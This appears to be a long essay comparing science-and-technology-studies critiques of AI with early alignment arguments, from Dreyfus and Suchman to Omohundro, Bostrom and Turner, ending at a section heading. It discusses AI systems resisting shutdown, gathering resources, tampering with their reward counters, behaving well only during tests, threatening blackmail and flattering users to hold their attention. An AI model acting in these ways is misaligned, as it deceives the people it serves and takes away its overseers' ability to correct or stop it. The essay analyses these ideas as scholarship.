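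He was also openly hostile to the idea of machines that escape their makers' control. He called it a commonplace of "bleeding-heart moralists" who had never noticed the crowds of people it takes to keep a machine running. AI models need such crowds too, in power stations, chip factories and data centres. But something can depend on others and still have aims, as Hegel's master, whom Winner brought into the debate, gave orders to the slave he depended on for everything.

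The theory's standards of evidence were another barrier. In *Reassembling the Social* (2005), Latour demanded that anyone who mentions an agency show "which trials have produced which observable traces". This is a sensible rule against inventing hidden forces, but in 2005 the AI systems that worried the alignment community did not exist, so they had left no traces. The geographer Andrew Barry has complained that the same rule makes researchers sceptical of anything that goes unrecorded. The lack of traces is a much weaker excuse now, since a model working on a long software task can leave a log of every command it runs.

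Actor-network theory allows the study of machine goals. A researcher could go through a model's logs, note each time something blocked the model, and describe what the model did next. But the theory doesn't explain why anyone should do this for an AI model rather than a photocopier, and scholars who had learned to see actors everywhere had little reason to look for a dangerous kind of actor.

### Power-seeking, redefined

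A 2026 article in the social theory journal *Thesis Eleven* takes the term "power-seeking" from the alignment community and gives it a new meaning. In alignment research, a power-seeking system gathers resources or influence because these would help it reach its goal, as the instrumental convergence argument predicts. The article treats such claims about future AI as apocalyptic prophecy, in which imaginary beings do imaginary things. It still uses the term because Latour's list of what objects can do, which includes allowing, encouraging and forbidding, has no word for accumulating power.

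Under the new definition, a nonhuman actor seeks power if it tends to extend its present programme of action in ways that would increase its ability to act or its control over others. It can do so alone or with people, and it does not need a goal. The article applies the definition to warships, which "agitate" for greater potency when countries compete in military spending, and to regulations, which grow from proposals into laws.

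The article's main example is the chatbot. Developers associate better models with more data and computing power, and a model trained repeatedly on its own output may deteriorate, so they still need text from people. Chatbots hold people's attention by flattering them, remembering what they said and never tiring of them. The article cites Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that people rated flattering chatbots as more moral and trustworthy than less flattering ones, and were less likely to apologise for bad behaviour after talking to the flattering ones. Promises about future models justify new data centres, which take land, water and electricity.

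The redefinition solves a problem for actor-network theory. Investors pay for machines that nobody has built, and legislators try to restrain conduct that hasn't happened yet. A scholar who accepts only observable traces can say little about either, but one who studies power-seeking can ask what an actor would gain if the promises came true. The redefinition also partly answers critics such as Susanne Lettow and Paul Rekret, who think that theories of acting objects neglect domination and capitalism. The resulting account resembles Winner's account of large systems that secure their own markets and supplies, and neither requires a machine with a mind.

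The case for discarding the original meaning is weaker. The article argues that language models reproduce patterns in human writing, so a model can threaten blackmail without a motive. That may explain where the words come from, but it doesn't show what the model would do if something blocked its way, which is what the original meaning is about.

The redefinition drops the idea of doing one thing for the sake of another. Suppose a company decides that its chatbot flatters people too much, and retrains it to be blunt and to end conversations sooner. If users then leave, the chatbot's power-seeking, in the new sense, has declined. An alignment researcher would also want to know whether the chatbot was blunt only during the company's tests and would return to flattery afterwards. Any gain in influence that followed would count as power-seeking under the new definition, but the definition doesn't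 distinguish a chatbot that behaved well in order to pass the tests from one whose training failed to last.

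## What did critics of earlier AI predict, and what happened?

Actor-network theorists said little about AI, but other scholars in and around STS studied it closely, mostly between the 1970s and the 1990s. Programmers still wrote an AI system's rules by hand then, and these scholars wanted to know what such rules leave out. Their findings made many in STS doubt later claims about what machines could do by themselves. These scholars also made predictions, several of which have failed.

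### Skill without rules

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the first sustained case against AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers of the time assumed that people think by applying rules to facts, mostly without noticing, so a programmer could in principle write the rules down. Dreyfus argued that a rule can't specify when to apply it. Someone has to judge whether it fits the situation, and if that judgement follows another rule, someone has to judge whether that rule fits too. He thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and a familiar world. A tired person sees a chair as something to sit on, without first working out its height and which way knees bend.

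Chess was Dreyfus's best-known example. He argued that a grandmaster takes in the whole board and sees where the promising moves are, while a program has to count through moves and replies. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, writes that Dreyfus became notorious for predicting that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Collins thinks Dreyfus was less wrong than he looks, because nobody expected that searching only a few moves further ahead, with a rough score for each position, would be enough. Dreyfus may well have been right about how grandmasters see the board, but his prediction was still wrong because a computer could win by a different method.

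The British sociologist Steve Woolgar was less interested in what machines could do than in how people draw the line between human and machine. In *Why Not a Sociology of Machines?* (1985), he asked why sociologists should study only AI's effects on society or the habits of its researchers, and proposed that they study how people draw this line. Because "intelligence" is a flexible word, both enthusiasts and critics can redraw it whenever a machine does something new. This is a useful warning about the whole debate, but following it means studying what people say about a machine more than the machine itself.

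### The photocopier

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist, came to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center as a doctoral student in 1979. Customers were complaining that a new copier was too complicated, although its advertisement promised that they only had to press a green button. As Suchman recalls in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, she persuaded her colleagues to install one and invite their co-workers to try it. She and the computer scientist Austin Henderson filmed the attempts. According to MIT Technology Review's *Field Work in the Tribal Office* (1998), one film shows Ron Kaplan, a well-known computational linguist, and Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, trying for an hour to make double-sided copies and then giving up. An executive who watched it assumed the two men had come from the loading dock.

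Other colleagues then built a computerised "expert help system" to guide users through copying. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), the thesis behind her 1987 book and her best-known study, analyses videotapes of people using the system for the first time. Some worked in pairs, so they explained to each other what they thought was happening. Users answered the system's questions about what they wanted to copy, and it then selected a plan and displayed the instructions step by step. It could detect only actions that changed the machine's state, such as pressing a button, closing a cover or putting paper in a tray. It could not detect the users' conversation or their search for a part that an instruction mentioned.

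In one session, two users wanted four copies of a multi-page document. The instructions were to load all the pages, but they loaded only the first. The sensors registered a document, so the system moved on to the next step, and the copier made four copies of page one. "So it made four of the first?" one user asked, and looked at the display, which showed that the copies were ready. She took this as confirmation and put in page two. The system's next step required her to remove the original, so when it detected paper in the tray, it again displayed the instruction to remove it, while she waited for the system to proceed.

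Anyone standing nearby would have understood the problem from her question. People deal with such troubles all the time, as when a child counts "six, eleven, eight" and a listener says "Eleven?" Conversation analysts call this "repair", and the copier's users had to do almost all of it.

Suchman argues more broadly that plans don't determine what people do. A shopping list specifies what should end up in the trolley, but not which aisles to go down or how to choose between brands. People work out the rest as they go, even when everything goes to plan. The designers had treated the plan as a full description of the activity, so the system couldn't tell when a user was following a different plan.

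Xerox learned from the films, and its later copiers displayed a picture of where the trouble was. MIT Technology Review reports that the average time to clear a paper jam fell from 28 minutes to less than one.

The study is unusual in STS because Suchman says she is breaking a rule of the field, that scholars should study how scientists produce their claims and not whether the claims are valid. She thought AI researchers had a mistaken model of human action and set out to show it. By *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), she was asking how people produce the effect of a machine as an agent, which is closer to Woolgar's question.

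### Unnoticed repair

Harry Collins, whose attack on Callon and Latour was discussed earlier, based his criticism of AI on tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words and usually learn from those who have it. In the 1970s he found that no laboratory had managed to build a new type of laser from published descriptions alone. In *Artificial Experts* (1990), he applied the idea of tacit knowledge to computers.

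*The science of artificial intelligence and its critics* (Collins, 2021) repeats an example from an earlier book. A man who is 69 inches tall wants to know his height in centimetres. He multiplies by 2.54 on a calculator, gets 175.26, and tells people he is 175 centimetres tall. Nobody's height is constant to a tenth of a millimetre, since it changes with breathing and hair. The man has corrected the calculator's answer without noticing, and he thinks the calculator is better at arithmetic than he is.

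The anthropologist Diana Forsythe found something similar among the builders of expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement. She did fieldwork in their laboratories in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The builders interviewed a doctor or an engineer and turned the answers into rules. They treated knowledge as something explicit inside one expert's head, and overlooked what people know only through doing the work or asking each other. Govia (2018), in *Beneath the Hype*, credits Forsythe with showing that the builders' own knowledge was local and not a universal common sense. When she asked about their work, they also left things out. They described solving problems and writing code, but not the meetings and equipment maintenance that took up much of the day.

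Suchman, Collins and Forsythe all found that a machine can look more capable than it is because people compensate for its shortcomings without noticing. So anyone who hears that a machine works by itself should ask who is compensating for it, and discount the claim accordingly.

The history of expert systems seemed to prove the critics right. Companies spent heavily on these systems in the 1980s. Some were valuable, such as XCON, which checked that customers' computer orders to the Digital Equipment Corporation included all the right parts. But XCON needed thousands of rules, and staff had to keep revising them as the products changed. Many other systems failed whenever a case fell outside their rules, and by the early 1990s the boom was over. Overselling and cheaper ordinary computers also contributed, but the critics had explained in advance why the rules would never be complete.

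That was good evidence that nobody can write down everything an expert knows, but much weaker evidence about machines that learn from examples, since nobody has to write the knowledge down for them.

### Predictions about language

Deep learning trains large networks of simple units on huge amounts of data instead of depending on hand-written rules. Collins thought it was a great advance but would not be enough. In *Artifictional intelligence*, Collins (2018) argued that nobody could foresee a time when machines would be embedded enough in society to do without human input. Conversational Leadership, a website, quotes the book's two main predictions. The first is that a computer would have to be a full part of human society before it could speak a natural language fluently, pass a severe Turing test and match human intelligence. (In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden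 person and a hidden machine and must tell which is which.) The second is that incremental progress with current techniques will not embed a computer in society.

In one test, Collins used Google Translate to put a sentence into another language and back again. "I field at short leg", a phrase from cricket, survived a trip through Hindi but came back from French as "I plant with short leg". Baum (2020), reviewing the book in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, agreed with Collins that the system failed because it had patterns in text but no model of cricket, or even of grammar. Baum works on catastrophic risks, and he also thought the argument that deep learning could not master language was probably correct, so sociologists were not the only ones to make this mistake. He was more doubtful that a machine has to take part in society, because most of the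 experts he had once surveyed thought a text or voice connection would be enough.

Collins's first claim has failed as a prediction about fluency. Language models built with deep learning are now fluent and can explain where a short leg stands in cricket, though they learned mainly from text and did not grow up in any society.

Collins's 2021 article uses the sentence "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too small", which is hard to translate into French because the translator has to know whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Before the article came out, the computer scientist Ernest Davis warned him that machines could now solve about 90% of such puzzles. Collins added a note saying that this made no difference, because people score nearly 100% and there were many other puzzles that machines could not solve.

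The severe Turing test is harder to assess. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold simultaneous five-minute conversations with a person and a model. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Collins could fairly say that this test was too easy, because he wants expert judges, much longer conversations and questions that depend on the social setting. But in 2021 he also wrote that he would be delighted to accept that a machine had simulated human intelligence once it could repair people's broken speech as well as they repair its output. Chatbots now make sense of misspelt and half-finished requests every day, which meets a good part of that standard.

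Collins and Thorne (2026) defend a revised position in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. They admit that AI keeps making breakthroughs that critics had called impossible, and say that neural networks come much closer to embedding themselves in society than earlier AI did. But they argue that the intelligence is still in the people who wrote the text. For example, in 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall puzzle, a problem about choosing between three doors, but about a year later language models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne attribute this to people discussing the puzzle online in the meantime or correcting the models by hand. They then invented a new version, which the models they tested answered very differently from people, and predicted that models would soon get that one right too.

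They may be right about the puzzle, but the explanation is too convenient because any failure can be put down to the model's limits and any success to people having supplied the answer. To test it, we need problems whose answers nobody had written down.

### Long tasks and new proofs

Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, in November 2026. He found it with Claude, an AI made by his employer, Anthropic. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach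 until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Someone looking for hidden human work could still point to that guidance.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) presents a result whose core algorithm a Claude model found with no human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves up to three of the variables. There are 2ⁿ combinations of values, so 30 variables already allow about a billion. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the time needed to solve the problem must grow exponentially with *n*, and had based many other results on this assumption. The paper proves it false with a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. OpenAI's AI refuted the same assumption, and Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential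 Time Refutation* (2026) reports that a computer has checked OpenAI's proof and that researchers posted simpler ones within days.

The model had learned its mathematics from people, but it cannot have copied the answer from them, because they had widely assumed the opposite. A computer that checks each step also makes no allowances, unlike the man with the calculator.

Collins and Thorne do think machines could contribute to what they call "hypernormal" science, where everyone agrees on the methods and progress means solving set puzzles. Their example is molecular biology. They could put mathematics in the same category because it has fixed rules of proof. But they also say that hypernormal science is limited only by time and resources and doesn't need creativity, which is hard to believe of a proof that overturned an assumption behind so much other work.

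Long software tasks bear more directly on Suchman's argument. In *Talk with Machines, Redux*, Suchman (2021) maintained that the argument of her 1987 book still held, and saw notably little progress towards machines capable of social interaction. She wrote that fitting a plan to its circumstances was "a profound, and unsolved, problem for computational machines". METR's measurements show that by November 2026 the best models could finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. No programmer could anticipate every error message in a week's work, so a model that finishes such a task has to revise its plans as it goes.

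Suchman was right that nobody can fully specify the abilities a plan takes for granted. Dreyfus and Collins had said much the same about skill and tacit knowledge. The mistake was to infer that machines would lack these abilities, because machines could acquire them in training without anybody specifying them. Dreyfus did consider networks that learn in later editions of his book, but he thought a network would need something like a human body and human needs to generalise as people do. Language models have neither, yet they generalise well enough to hold a conversation.

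### What still holds

Language models do depend on people. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* groups them with writing, print and internet search, as ways for people to use information that others have created. They also depend on people after the first stage of training, when, as Collins describes, companies try to bring them into line with accepted ethics. He contrasts this with children, who absorb a moral sense as they learn to speak, and connects it with the models' tendency to make things up. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One didn't seem to exist, and two were altered titles of books by other people.

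But the source of a system's knowledge doesn't determine what the system can do with it. People also learn most of what they know from others, and nobody concludes that they can't act for themselves.

Collins and Thorne have a stronger case about knowledge that nobody publishes. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. It was well written and its author was a physics professor, but they decided not to follow it up because they had never heard of the author or the journal and the style seemed wrong. Specialists learn to make such judgements largely by talking to each other, and a model trained on published text misses those conversations. This limit may not last, since a laboratory could record its meetings and give a model the transcripts. For now, the limit is consistent with METR's finding that models do worse on work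 that calls for judgement.

Meaning still depends on social context. Whether 175.26 is a good answer depends on whether someone is describing a person or machining a part. Timaite and Castelle cite Collins's 1990 book for the stronger view that "intelligence" is something observers ascribe, so claims about it make sense only in a social context. That may be true of the word, but the 3-SAT algorithm works regardless of what anyone calls the system that found it.

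Looking for hidden human work is still good advice, but how much of a system's apparent ability to attribute to that work depends on the case. The share should be large when a company shows off a chatbot in a demonstration its staff have rehearsed, and small when a model works unattended for hours and an automatic test decides whether the software runs, although people still chose the task and wrote the test.

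### Stupid machines and dangerous ones

The critics' view of what machines could do also shaped their view of the danger. In *Computer says*, a review of *Artifictional Intelligence*, Timms (2018) sums up Collins's warning that people are in danger of surrendering everyday life to stupid computers, not of being enslaved by superintelligent ones. One of Collins's cases is an airline system that did not recognize "Harry" and "Harold" Collins as the same person. People do defer to bad software, and the warning holds regardless of what the best models can do.

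In his 2021 article, Collins also says that people who fear a takeover by intelligent machines treat intelligence as a single quantity, so that more of it automatically makes a machine more powerful and dangerous. He thinks a machine would be inclined to overpower people only if it had the kind of intelligence that can form its own culture. That is level five of his six levels of AI, and he places the machines of the time at level two. He adds that it would probably be sensible not to build level five, in case it developed in a way people regretted.

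Collins gives little argument for making culture the condition. He accepts that the computers in power stations and missile launchers could already destroy us by accident, with hardly any intelligence, so he knew that a machine can be dangerous without human-like understanding. But the tests he and Suchman devised were about conversation and shared understanding, and a machine could do badly on those and still be good at getting around obstacles to a goal.

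## What did the early alignment arguments claim?

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued against the belief that machines produce only what people have put into them, and that people can therefore always step in and change what a machine does. He used the example of computers, some of which could already beat their programmers at checkers.

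A simple game program gave fixed weights to factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement, and played the move with the highest score. A learning program also periodically reviewed earlier games to work out which weights best fitted the wins. After 10 to 20 hours, it could clearly outplay the person who had written it. The programmer had decided what the program should take into account, but no longer knew how it would play.

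### Wiener and Good

Wiener mainly worried that a machine could finish its task before people understood what it was doing, even if they might eventually be able to understand any machine. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he gets no signals from them about his position. An off switch is likewise useless to someone who finds out too late that something is wrong. If a bottle factory is programmed to maximize productivity, the owner may go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

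Speed is dangerous because instructions are usually incomplete. Wiener retold the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He also thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day control nuclear weapons. Their designers would have to train them on war games, because nobody would survive enough real nuclear wars to provide the training. If the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules while destroying the country. Wiener therefore argued that people should make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

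Wiener's factory and war machine don't resist their operators. He considered resistance only in a passage on slavery, where he observed that owners want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together. He thought clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters, but he didn't explain why an intelligent machine would stop obeying.

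Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces today's fears of human extinction to Wiener's essay and contrasts them with a sociotechnical view of safety. Wang reads Wiener as suggesting that capable machines may question human control, try to reverse it and then dominate us. The slavery passage partly supports this reading. But the essay already makes a sociotechnical argument, because most of it is about a person and a machine working together at different speeds, and the bottle factory's owner is as much a part of the problem as the program.

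The British statistician Irving John Good added the idea of machines that design machines. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one. He thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

Good's better-known version of the argument came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and that it would be the last invention people needed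 to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge quoted this proviso in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and objected that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before the end of the twentieth century, which was wrong. He also thought it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, a description that fits today's leading AI systems well. The weak point in his argument is the claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns fits into two years. If each one instead takes 10% longer than the last, because the easy improvements come first or new designs need new factories, machines still improve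 but there is no explosion. Good's definition is compatible with either outcome.

### Yudkowsky on motives

The alignment community seems to have rediscovered Wiener's ideas rather than simply building on his work and Good's. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, wrote that as far as he could tell there were "no existing major works to cite" on the subject. A later LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, expresses surprise at how closely Wiener had anticipated the site's own discussions.

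Yudkowsky began by attacking anthropomorphism, a fault critics often find in the alignment community. He cited an experiment in which psychologists told people stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. When participants retold the stories or answered questions about them, they still tended to treat Uncomp as if it had human limits. Reeves and Nass had drawn on similar evidence to study people's responses to machines. Yudkowsky concluded that people's impressions of a machine are a bad guide to what it will do.

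Eliezer Yudkowsky pictured all possible minds as a huge map on which humans occupy a tiny circle. Two AI designs might differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia. He therefore argued that we can't infer what an AI system will do just from what it could do. His example of this mistake was reasoning that because a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. He thought people make the same mistake when they expect AI to cure diseases or wipe out humanity simply because it could.

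Yudkowsky used the idea of an "optimization process", a system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities, instead of a human-like mind. When a friend drives you to the airport in a city you don't know, you can predict where you will end up without being able to predict any of the turns. The idea is less anthropomorphic than the word "goal" suggests, because natural selection is also an optimization process and has no mind.

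Yudkowsky also argued that being able to change its own goals doesn't give an AI system a reason to do so. He was answering a common objection that nobody could make an AI system safe, because it could rewrite its own code and remove any restriction. He gave the example that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently doesn't want people to die. By the same reasoning, a system that starts with a bad goal would have a reason to keep it.

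Yudkowsky distinguished "technical failure", when the system doesn't work as its makers think, from "philosophical failure", when it works but they were trying to build the wrong thing. He feared most that researchers would accumulate algorithms that worked, without understanding why, and trust the result to be friendly. Weizenbaum had described large programs in much the same terms thirty years earlier, though Weizenbaum feared what officials would do with them.

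### Omohundro's chess robot

Yudkowsky advised against making predictions about all possible AI systems, but the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made one in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" would show certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He summarised the argument in a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

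Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built it. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot would improve its own software, because a better algorithm helps in every later game. But an accidental change to its goal would also affect every later game, so the robot has a reason to state its goal exactly and protect it.

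The next step comes from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using fuel without ending up better off. An agent avoids such losses if it behaves as though it assigns each outcome a number, called a utility, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Under markets and natural selection, agents suffer only for the inconsistencies that rivals happen to exploit. Omohundro argued that a system that could inspect itself would look for all its inconsistencies, remove any that didn't take too many resources to fix, and end up close to the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks.

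Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot would try to stop people from switching it off, since it can't play chess when it is off. It would also gather space, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, and it would have no built-in reason to care whom it hurt. He compared it to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

The robot's behaviour depends heavily on how its designers write the goal down. If they tell it to maximise the number in its register of games won, it can raise the number without playing, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever wired to its pleasure centre. Wiener would have called this goal an imitation of the intended purpose.

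In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument that an AI would protect itself to the remark that a chess player that is turned off can't play chess. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, while adults at his lectures had stood up red-faced to dispute it. The short version is stronger than the long one because it requires only a robot that can foresee the effect of being turned off and acts on what it foresees, rather than a perfectly rational agent.

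### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, accepted the idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. Bostrom wrote of instrumental reasons instead, and separated the question of which goals an AI system could have from what it would do to reach them.

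The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He compared the thesis to David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, and *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* makes the same comparison. But Bostrom didn't think the thesis depended on Hume, because even if everyone who fully grasps a moral truth must act on it, a system might plan brilliantly and still lack whatever it takes to grasp moral truths. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This indifference may well be irrational, but it wouldn't stop the man from planning well.

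The thesis is hard to refute, partly because Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves out which goals are worth having. For the same reason, it tells us little about what companies will build. Bostrom acknowledged this limit in a note, explaining that the thesis is about what is logically possible. He added that it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi than one with human values. He made that guess before companies trained models on vast amounts of human writing. Such models at least learn what people value, though a model can describe a value without acting on it.

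Instrumental convergence is the claim that some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. With the steps between the two theses filled in, the argument is:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent AI system need not value human welfare.
2. For most final goals, an agent is more likely to succeed if it stays in operation, keeps its present goal, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and gains resources.
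3. A sufficiently intelligent agent will recognise this and act on it.
4. In some situations, a very capable agent could achieve more of its goal by acting against people than by cooperating with them.
5. Therefore, a very capable agent whose final goal leaves out human welfare would act against people in those situations, even though nobody gave it a hostile goal.

Bostrom gives the example of a system that calculates decimals of pi. It might cooperate with people as long as that produced more decimals, but if it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". On this account, a system's good behaviour while it is weak is little evidence of how it will behave once it is strong.

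Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources a system gathers. A system that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recheck the count. Bostrom added that this happens only if the extra checks don't use up anything that matters to its goals and it has no better use for the resources.

He also listed exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, or delete part of a goal if storing that part takes too much memory. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, so he thought keeping its goals was in a sense more fundamental than survival.

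The conclusion follows if each step is true, but it is conditional. Predicting a disaster also requires assuming that somebody will build such an agent and that its goal will leave out human welfare. Wiener's incomplete instructions and Yudkowsky's two kinds of failure are reasons to expect a wrong goal, but they don't establish how often agents will have one.

### One outcome against three

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student, and colleagues gave part of the convergence thesis a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which they published in its final version in 2021. A toy case in the same spirit shows how the reasoning works. Suppose a robot can let its operators switch it off, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and choose between B, C and D. Its goal is a ranking of the four outcomes. Someone who knows nothing about the goal may treat each outcome as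 equally likely to come first, so:

P(staying on is best) = P(B first) + P(C first) + P(D first) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4

Counting the possible rankings gives the same result. Four outcomes can be ranked in 24 ways, and A, the shutdown outcome, comes first in 6 of them. Swapping A with B, C or D in any of those 6 produces a ranking for which staying on is best, so each goal that favours shutdown has three counterparts that favour staying on. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, it would be best for 99% of goals.

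The robot in this example doesn't fear death or dislike people. Staying on is better under most goals because it keeps more options open. But the exact share depends on how one counts the outcomes. If C and D differ only in ways that don't matter under any goal, they count as one outcome, and the share falls to two thirds. The example also assumes that staying on has no downside. If the robot had to fight its operators to stay on, it might do better under some goals by letting them switch it off.

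Turner and colleagues also warned that the move that brings an agent more power is not necessarily the one more likely to be best. They measure power roughly by how well the agent could do from a given position, averaged over possible goals. In one of their small examples, going north leads to more power than going north-east (3/4 against 2/3), but it is not more likely to be the best move.

The 2021 theorems covered agents that always make the best possible choice, which no real system does. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extended them to any "retargetable" way of making decisions, roughly one that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing its settings. The extended theorems apply to a robot that chooses carelessly if it can pursue B, C or D as readily as A, but not to one that accepts shutdown whatever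 its settings.

Even so, Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts power-seeking only for "most parameter settings" of the reward function, and only insofar as trained systems optimise the reward they were trained on. Developers don't pick those settings at random. They may reward a model for stopping when asked, which favours the 6 rankings with A first, or reward it only for finished tasks, which unintentionally favours the other 18. Training may also produce a system that pursues something other than its reward, or nothing consistent. Three in four is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about a system, but knowledge of how it was trained or how it behaves in tests is a better guide.

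### Minds, markets and speed

The agent in these arguments has a lasting goal about the state of the world, can foresee what will happen if someone switches it off, and counts that as a loss. Kenton and colleagues' test requires less than this, since their mouse passes even though it may have no idea that anyone could remove it from the ice. Deep Blue never resisted being switched off, because it compared only chess positions and had no representation of its power switch. Omohundro's robot models the room as well as the game. The argument therefore applies much better to a system that plans for days and knows something about its own situation than to one that answers a single question.

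Other assumptions came from economics. Omohundro borrowed the idea that an agent loses out if its preferences are inconsistent, and Bostrom pointed out a weakness in that kind of reasoning. Someone who never meets a clever bookmaker, or who refuses to bet, can hold inconsistent beliefs without losing much, and fixing the inconsistencies takes effort. This weakens the claim that every advanced system will become perfectly rational, but not the simpler claim that resources are useful for most goals.

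Bostrom's most dramatic predictions, such as an AI system colonising the universe with self-copying probes, concern a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals. He conceded that agents with rivals of similar power might not find expansion worthwhile, and that strategy among them raised complications nobody fully understood. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether a singleton was likely in a debate that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as a book in 2013. Hanson expected improvements to spread among many firms and projects, as they usually have in the past, while Yudkowsky thought a single system might improve itself fast enough to leave everyone else behind.

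That disagreement is largely about the pace of technology, as is Good's explosion. Pace determines whether people would have time to notice and correct a bad goal and whether one system could get far ahead, but not whether a chess robot has a reason to stay switched on. Good's claim that an explosion would follow automatically is the part of the early arguments closest to the determinism that STS scholars had rejected, and neither of Bostrom's theses depends on it.

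In one passage that MacKenzie and Wajcman might have accepted, Bostrom wrote that mechanised looms made cloth more cheaply, but that the Luddite weavers had good reasons to oppose them because the looms threatened their livelihood. He concluded that what counts as better technology depends on its "particular social context" and on whose values one uses to judge it. But he dropped the social context in the next paragraph, where his account of the danger begins. There he turned to the singleton, for which other people's values no longer matter unless it happens to share them.

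### Where the texts appeared

These early alignment arguments appeared outside the journals of STS and media studies. Wiener's essay came out in *Science*, where any scholar of technology could have found it. Good's was in *Advances in Computers*, a series for computer scientists, and Omohundro's paper is in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. The final version of Yudkowsky (2008) is a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom co-edited. Bostrom's paper appeared in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*, and Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog.

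The citations are just as separate. Wiener's essay has no reference list. The first six sections of Yudkowsky's chapter cite 14 works, mostly on evolution, psychology and computing, along with the film *The Matrix*, and none is from STS or the philosophy of technology. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* cites 22 works in its text and notes, mostly by analytic philosophers or other writers on advanced AI, and none is from STS. The closest is Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which Bostrom cites for ELIZA, an example of a simple program that people credit with too much intelligence. He does not mention Weizenbaum's warning about programs that nobody understands.

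## How separate were the communities, and why?

Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's early papers cite no work from STS, but two reference lists are too few to show how separate the fields were. Nobody appears to have measured how often STS scholars and alignment researchers cite each other, which would be the obvious test. The closest studies compare AI safety with AI ethics, which is only a proxy for STS.

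### Who writes with whom

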